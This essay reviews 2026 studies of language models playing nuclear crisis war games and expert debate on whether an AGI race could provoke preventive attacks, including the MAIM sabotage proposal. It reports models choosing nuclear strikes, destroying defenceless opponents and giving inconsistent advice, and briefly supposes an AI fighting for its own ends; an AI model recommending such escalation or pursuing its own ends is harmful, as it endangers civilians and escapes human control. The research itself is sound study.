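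The prompt described a large first-strike advantage, but the rules did not let either side disarm the other. Even the most intense exchange destroyed only about 18 per cent of a side's nuclear forces in a turn, before an adjustment for relative strength. The side that chose the higher level of escalation gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game, while deaths were not part of the victory conditions. The scenario is therefore better evidence of how models respond to a frightening prompt than of what they would do if their missiles were vulnerable.

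In other games the models had different motives. When the prompt described one country as rising and the other as declining, they argued in every game for acting before the balance shifted, which is the reasoning behind preventive attack. Time limits also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons all eight times it played a side in games with a deadline, but only one of the six times it did so in games without one. On the last turn of one game, when it was losing a contest for mineral deposits, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and then used a nuclear weapon to avoid losing the deposits, not to forestall an attack.

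Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. But he reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even when told in the prompt that survival required striking first.

The models' predictions also show that too little fear can be dangerous. On a scale where full nuclear war counted as 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next moves by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated them by 55. But Gemini made its worst mistake when it expected restraint. Near the end of one game, it dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff. Shortly afterward, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes, and the accident rule escalated them to full nuclear war.

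In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a simpler game that shows mutual suspicion more clearly. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could only attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a model were attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four conditions.

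| Condition | Games with an attack | Only one attacker | Two or more attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 52 | 25 | 27 |
| Three players, unknown length | 65 | 14 | 51 |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 80 | 28 | 52 |
| Two players who could exchange messages, unknown length | 34 | 27 | 7 |

Greed could explain any of these attacks, because attacking a peaceful rival brought the best payoff. But messages cut the number of games in which both sides attacked from 27 to seven, while leaving the number of one-sided attacks almost unchanged. We would expect this if messages reassured players who were afraid but did little to restrain those who wanted to win, although some one-sided attacks may also have come from fear.

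In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would remove the danger of surprise. But either player could break that promise without warning, the same problem Fearon's gunslingers had.

All 80 games with a known final round led to an attack, and 60 of them finished in the first round. In the last round, a player has no future cooperation to protect, so attacking is the better choice. If both players expect an attack then, they have no reason to wait in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Several models wrote out this argument. A deadline can therefore cause an attack even if neither side becomes more afraid of the other.

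### How much depends on the prompt and the rules

Three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, and two of them produced very different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked it to advise a country that could win at once by destroying an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave it multiple-choice questions about crises involving real nuclear-armed states.

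| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis with a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Crisis that ends on a fixed turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Told to win against a rival that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation chosen from five options | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some are shares of games and others are shares of single answers. But they vary far too much for any one of them to measure how willing GPT-5.2 is to start a nuclear war.

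In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the goal of the game may matter more than the model. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

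League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could have affected the results. Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the goal and how players choose their moves. That would test their explanation against that of the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data full of writing about coercion and nuclear strategy.

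Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In Touchent's scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already certain to win without nuclear weapons. It launched them in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and never with a Japanese one. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. Claude's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs or victims, which the prompt did not. Touchent suspects that this comes from how people write about nuclear weapons in Japanese, but could not inspect the training data. Five of the nine models Touchent tested launched in most runs in every language.

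Jensen and colleagues tested frightening language more directly. They used 76 escalation scenarios and asked eight models every question five times. Some versions added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The added text raised the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Because it combined a threat to survival with a suggested response, we cannot tell which part mattered.

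Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others.

### Where people and models differ

People and models both respond to the danger of waiting, and communication or trust makes both less likely to attack. Their behaviour differs more when the opponent poses no threat. In the laboratory games, spite did not lead people to attack, but several models destroyed a defenceless opponent in nearly every run, even when they were about to win anyway. This is not a fair comparison, because Touchent's prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win. People given that instruction in a board game might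 well do the same.

A few researchers have compared people and models in the same crisis. Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China war game with no nuclear options, by Max Lamparth and others, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play their scenarios, so their results cannot show whether human experts would have done better.

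The models in Payne's games also never chose any of the eight concessions among their 30 options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. They sometimes reduced the violence, but at most they returned their forces to where they had started. Powell's argument for stability depends on governments making concessions, as real governments did over Berlin. However, several of Payne's prompts warned that backing down would lose the country its allies or invite new challenges, and the scoring treated every crisis as a contest that one side must lose, so human players would also have had strong reasons not to concede.

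League and Dawson point out that war games also push human players towards action, since doing nothing makes the game dull. They add that running one model a thousand times only measures its bias more precisely. A model may also repeat events from its training data. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

It is risky to treat the models' reasoning as support for theories of deterrence, because developers train them on huge collections of human writing that include a great deal of Cold War strategy. Payne reports that the models reasoned about credibility much as Schelling did, and Chupilkin found arguments for preemption in the models' private notes. But a model that repeats Schelling's argument is not independent evidence for it. Laboratory subjects who have never heard of Schelling provide better evidence, even though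 they play for small stakes.

AI companies have also replaced the models in these studies with newer ones, which may behave differently. Researchers cannot assume a newer model will be safer, because GPT-5.2 looked cautious in Payne's games only when the scenario had no deadline.

For now, models are more likely to advise leaders than to replace them. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Horowitz's narrower list has four. Other groups are testing models as opponents for human players. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes an Arctic war game designed to test whether an AI-run Russia could pursue consistent aims against NATO under limits on escalation.

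An adviser can still influence a crisis by choosing which options a leader sees. Jensen and colleagues found that when a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that the same model might give the opposite advice if asked again.

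## Could a lead in AI itself invite attack?

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI projects because it feared falling behind, so the evidence is expert argument. The worry is that if one state comes close to building AI that would give it a decisive advantage, its rival might attack before it succeeds. A decisive advantage means a lead so large that the rival could no longer resist or retaliate effectively. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. They usually discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability.

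### How prevention could turn into reciprocal fear

An attack of this kind would be preventive, because the attacker would fear what its rival could do later. The political scientist Karl Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker could bomb data centres, chip factories or power stations, hack the AI models, or assassinate researchers. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these methods against states developing nuclear weapons.

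The leading state could promise not to abuse its advantage, but nobody could enforce that promise once it was dominant. Fearon's gunslingers had the same commitment problem.

If the leading state came to expect an attack, it would have a reason to preemptively destroy the missiles or hacking units that threatened its data centres. The trailing state could foresee this, so it would have to fear an imminent attack as well as future weakness. Both states would then be in the position of Schelling's householder and burglar.

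A state that is ahead may also fear being overtaken. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington research institute, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that CNAS suggested striking the data centers and that many critics called the idea reckless. Chinese officials who read the suggestion would have a reason to prepare for an attack, even though it comes from one institute and is not American policy.

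### Gradual gains and sudden gains

OpenAI's 2026 paper on international security compares two ways AI might improve. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of which leads in AI that matters for military advantage. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other country, which is permanently behind, can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

In the first case, AI improves gradually as a country devotes more resources to it. The trailing country would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting, so it has little reason to attack. In the second case, AI improves abruptly and quickly brings a decisive advantage. Waiting could then be worse for the trailing country than a war.

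A simple inequality shows why this difference matters. Let p be the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage if its rival leaves it alone, L what the rival would then lose, and C what an attack would cost the rival, including any retaliation. If an attack is sure to stop the leader, it pays when

**C < p × L.**

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader gained a decisive advantage, and 30 if it attacked to prevent that. The rival does better by attacking only if the chance of a decisive advantage is above 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, its expected loss from waiting is 10, so it should wait; at 50 per cent, the expected loss is 50, so it does better by attacking. If the leader's gains were gradual, the rival might lose only 20 by waiting, and attacking would leave it worse off even if the leader's advantage were certain.

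An attack might also fail, or delay the leader by only a few months. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, the tipping point rises from 30 to 60 per cent.

Nuclear weapons can change the result in either direction. Suppose an attack that would otherwise bring a loss of 30 also carries a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000. Its expected loss is 130, so attacking cannot be better than waiting when the loss from waiting is 100. But a government that expected its rival to use a decisive advantage to destroy it might put the loss from waiting at 1,000. If the attack were sure to work, the tipping point would then be only 13 per cent.

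The same arithmetic shows how reciprocal fear could start. Suppose again that the trailing state would lose 100 if the leader gained a decisive advantage and 30 if it attacked, and that the chance of a decisive advantage is 20 per cent. The trailing state expects to lose 20 by waiting, so it waits. If it also sees a 20 per cent chance that the leader will strike its missiles first, and would lose 80 in that strike, the expected loss from waiting rises by 16 to 36. Attacking is then the better choice, though neither fear would have been enough by itself to make it so.

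Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as hacking, and ordinary ones elsewhere. It could cause the same problem as a general leap in AI if one of those extraordinary abilities threatened the rival's missiles or command network. It might matter much less if the AI excelled at something like drug design instead.

The assumption that the trailing country stays behind may be wrong. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and then putting the technology to better use. Chinese leaders would then want to steal American research rather than destroy it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

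### Deterring superintelligence by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang tried to turn the temptation to attack into a deterrent. They reasoned that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so those states would threaten to sabotage any project that came too close to building one. The states might begin with covert operations to spoil a model's training and then, if necessary, physically attack data centres.

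If every major power expected its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none would dare to make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They thought it could be stable if governments maintained it by explaining in advance how their sabotage might escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see enough of what happened inside them.

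Mutual assured destruction leaves each country's cities exposed to the other's missiles, and MAIM would leave each country's data centres exposed to the other's sabotage. But nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, whereas sabotage would come before the rival had attacked anyone. If the threat of sabotage failed to deter, carrying it out would be a preventive attack.

Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the strategy assumes. Participants in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* faced this difficulty when they had to judge whether to believe the timelines of a fictional Chinese AI programme and the technical claims of an American company that wanted government support.

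The openness about data centres that the strategy recommends would help with part of this problem. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but would find it much harder to tell whether researchers had discovered a better training method. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could make important discoveries inside a small data centre that outsiders cannot observe.

Even with good information, states would have to agree on what should trigger sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear line. *Refining MAIM*, by the AI safety research institute MIRI, concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. If a state published a ladder of possible responses, a rival would know what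 might happen, but not exactly how much progress would provoke it. The rival could cross the line without knowing it, or claim afterwards that it had not known.

Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there could be hundreds of targets, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Suppose a project can continue with half its computing power. To stop it, an attacker must destroy four sites if the total is spread evenly over six, but 101 if it is spread evenly over 200. Even then, a copy of the trained model might survive elsewhere.

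An attacker could use covert sabotage instead of hitting so many buildings, since one corrupted piece of software might spoil work at every site. But the target can improve its security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

A missile attack would be hard to keep limited. Officers who saw ballistic missiles approaching might not know whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads until they landed. Their government might face the choice Admiral Burke described, between firing on uncertain information and risking the loss of its own missiles.

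Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths from an attack, and perhaps the pressure to retaliate. Mueller notes that a government trying to deter attacks might instead put its data centres near cities, because killing civilians would make retaliation more likely. The two approaches conflict because MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, while a government that wants to finish its own project will try to protect it.

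Smaller attacks carry less risk of nuclear retaliation, but they are harder to deter. The threat of punishment has little effect if the attacker thinks its victim cannot identify it. Mueller and two colleagues have also pointed out that a trailing state might accept retaliation in kind, because the leader has more to lose from an exchange of attacks on AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while its rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that good stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that threats of sabotage may arise by default, but adds that stability would require both sides to have sufficient visibility and ability to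 carry out sabotage.

The reply is a good reason to plan for sabotage even if one dislikes the idea, but it doesn't show that the result would be stable. Each side's ability to see and sabotage the other's project could change within months, and deterrence could fail as soon as one side could no longer do both well enough.

### Would even a large lead make a first strike safe enough to try?

How much a trailing state could lose depends on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. The 2026 essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers three ways in which a country far ahead in AI might overcome a nuclear deterrent. The leading country could destroy its rival's weapons or command system in a first strike, build defences against retaliation, or manage the conflict so that the victim never decides to retaliate.

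The essay argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. Even an attacker that had found the enemy's submarines might have to fire much of its arsenal at wide areas of ocean to be confident of sinking them. An attack on the command system would more realistically delay retaliation by minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons.

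Defences would be expensive and slow to build. According to the essay's estimate, the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile during its launch. A rival could also get around missile defences by using a coastal torpedo or smuggling in a bomb. But the essay considers it plausible that a first strike combined with a defence against the surviving missiles could succeed, even if neither would alone.

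The third method would avoid a direct attack. A much richer country could demand one small concession after another, back its demands with overwhelming conventional forces, and use AI to persuade the rival's leaders that resistance was hopeless. But nobody can predict which demand would lead a frightened or humiliated leader to use nuclear weapons. The rival's leaders could also have their own AI advisers to help them resist manipulation.

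The essay reaches different conclusions about different rivals of the United States:

- **China** could probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could use it to develop better protection for its weapons.
- **Russia** has a large and varied arsenal but little ability to compete in AI. Its economy and conventional forces might become obsolete until the state was vulnerable to political collapse.
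- **Smaller nuclear powers** are more exposed to a disarming strike, and many depend on larger countries for trade or supplies.

In this account, a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a country time to improve it, and a country without advanced AI cannot make good use of that time. The essay compares this to a hypothetical mid-1950s in which the United States has a fully developed intercontinental missile while Soviet forces still depend on bombers. The Americans would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could catch up, and the Soviets before the Americans used their advantage.

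How large a lead an attacker needs also depends on how much damage it will accept. In the discussion of the essay, one reader suggested that an AI fighting for its own ends might accept losing 99 per cent of its side's infrastructure, because the surviving copies could rebuild. The author agreed that such an attacker would need a smaller lead, and thought that authoritarian governments might also accept more damage than democracies. A democratic United States would not attack China unless it were almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response.

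Fearon is more confident that nuclear deterrence will survive. He argues in the 2025 RAND collection that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. If each of 1,000 independent steps worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole plan would succeed only 37 per cent of the time.

A defender can also make itself unpredictable. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence cannot predict the choice. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

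Fearon thinks economic growth from AI would not give a country much power over a nuclear-armed rival either. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. If Fearon is right, a state that keeps a secure nuclear force has less to fear from falling behind in AI, and so less reason to attack.

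He admits that he cannot rule out every imaginable AI ability. If AI could control the minds of enemy leaders, for example, nuclear weapons would offer little protection. But he points out that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with the laws of physics, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. An argument for preventive attack therefore has to specify what the AI would do and why the rival could not counter it. Pimpale's case that AI could make counterforce affordable by the mid-2030s does this, so it is easier to examine than a general claim that superintelligence would be unstoppable.

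Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He sees more danger in an intense crisis, when better first-strike weapons could increase each side's fear of the other.

### What leaders believe about AI

A trailing government might attack even if Fearon is right, because it has to act on what it expects. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how soon it arrives or what it can do.

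In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applied them to AGI. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises it as a warning that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how much AI might change could prepare them, but it could also convince them that they must not let a rival develop powerful AI first.

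RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. A cautious government might act on the worst plausible value of p in the inequality, while another might refuse to start a war based on an estimate that nobody can justify.

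Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, both writing for RAND, disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could reduce the risk of miscalculation. Brundage, who expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, thinks speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed, and competitors who expect a decisive advantage have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

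*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a lesson from Cold War nuclear policy to AI. It proposes making the network of companies, computers and power supplies behind American AI more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. This is close to Wohlstetter's case for bomber shelters, but protecting a retaliatory force need not threaten anyone. If a rival expects an AI project to give its owner dominance, protecting that project may make the rival want to attack before the protection is finished.

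Governments could also try to make falling behind in AI less frightening. Mueller suggests technology exchanges, openness about AI projects, or even deliberately leaving some AI infrastructure vulnerable. Shared dangers might also help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Such models show when cooperation would make sense, but the result depends on the dangers and benefits the modeller assigns to AGI.

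### If AI takes years to change military power

Preventive attack makes most sense if a breakthrough quickly becomes usable power, but many experts expect a delay. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to a person offered a feast with their jaw wired shut. CNAS argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence, and might sometimes be unable to. Mueller expected AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and thought that armed forces and economies would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

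Fearon attributes part of the delay to the work people would still have to do. Even if AI designed an excellent drone swarm, they would have to build factories, settle disputes between organisations and train units to use it. Winter-Levy similarly says in his interview with Rodriguez that governments would need time for testing and new procedures even if the technology changed overnight.

A delay gives the trailing state time to copy the technology or protect its weapons, which makes waiting less dangerous. Pruet and colleagues note that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. But the delay can differ between uses of AI, since new software can enter service much sooner than new hardware. Slow adoption across the economy is therefore weaker evidence of safety than slow adoption in the few uses that threaten a nuclear force.

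### Which premises could researchers measure?

Nobody can measure the chance of a decisive advantage directly, but researchers could test several of the assumptions behind it. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking National Inference Compute, which is how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and Compute Mobilization Latency, which is how long a government needs to bring computing power into use for an emergency. CNAS also wants the US government to monitor the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds.

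| Premise | What researchers could measure | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains come suddenly | How much faster military research goes as computing power increases | Whether steady progress will continue |
| One country is far ahead | National Inference Compute and the performance gap between the best models | Secret models and how well each country uses its computers |
| A lead quickly becomes military power | Compute Mobilization Latency and the time from design to working weapon | How fast governments would move in an emergency |
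| Sabotage would stop a project | How many sites hold most of its computing power and how long repairs take | Hidden copies of the model |
| Nuclear forces would become vulnerable | Trials against launchers and submarines that are trying to hide | How well wartime deception would work |

How much a government expects to lose by coming second is harder to measure, because it depends on what the government thinks its rival would do with the advantage. War games like those at CSIS could vary how close players think a rival is to a decisive advantage and record when they choose to attack.

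Publishing the measurements could lower or raise the risk of attack. A trailing government would have a reason to wait if they showed that its rival's lead is small or that the rival's AI is improving gradually. But if they showed that a sudden jump is a few months away, that government could learn how long it has left to attack.
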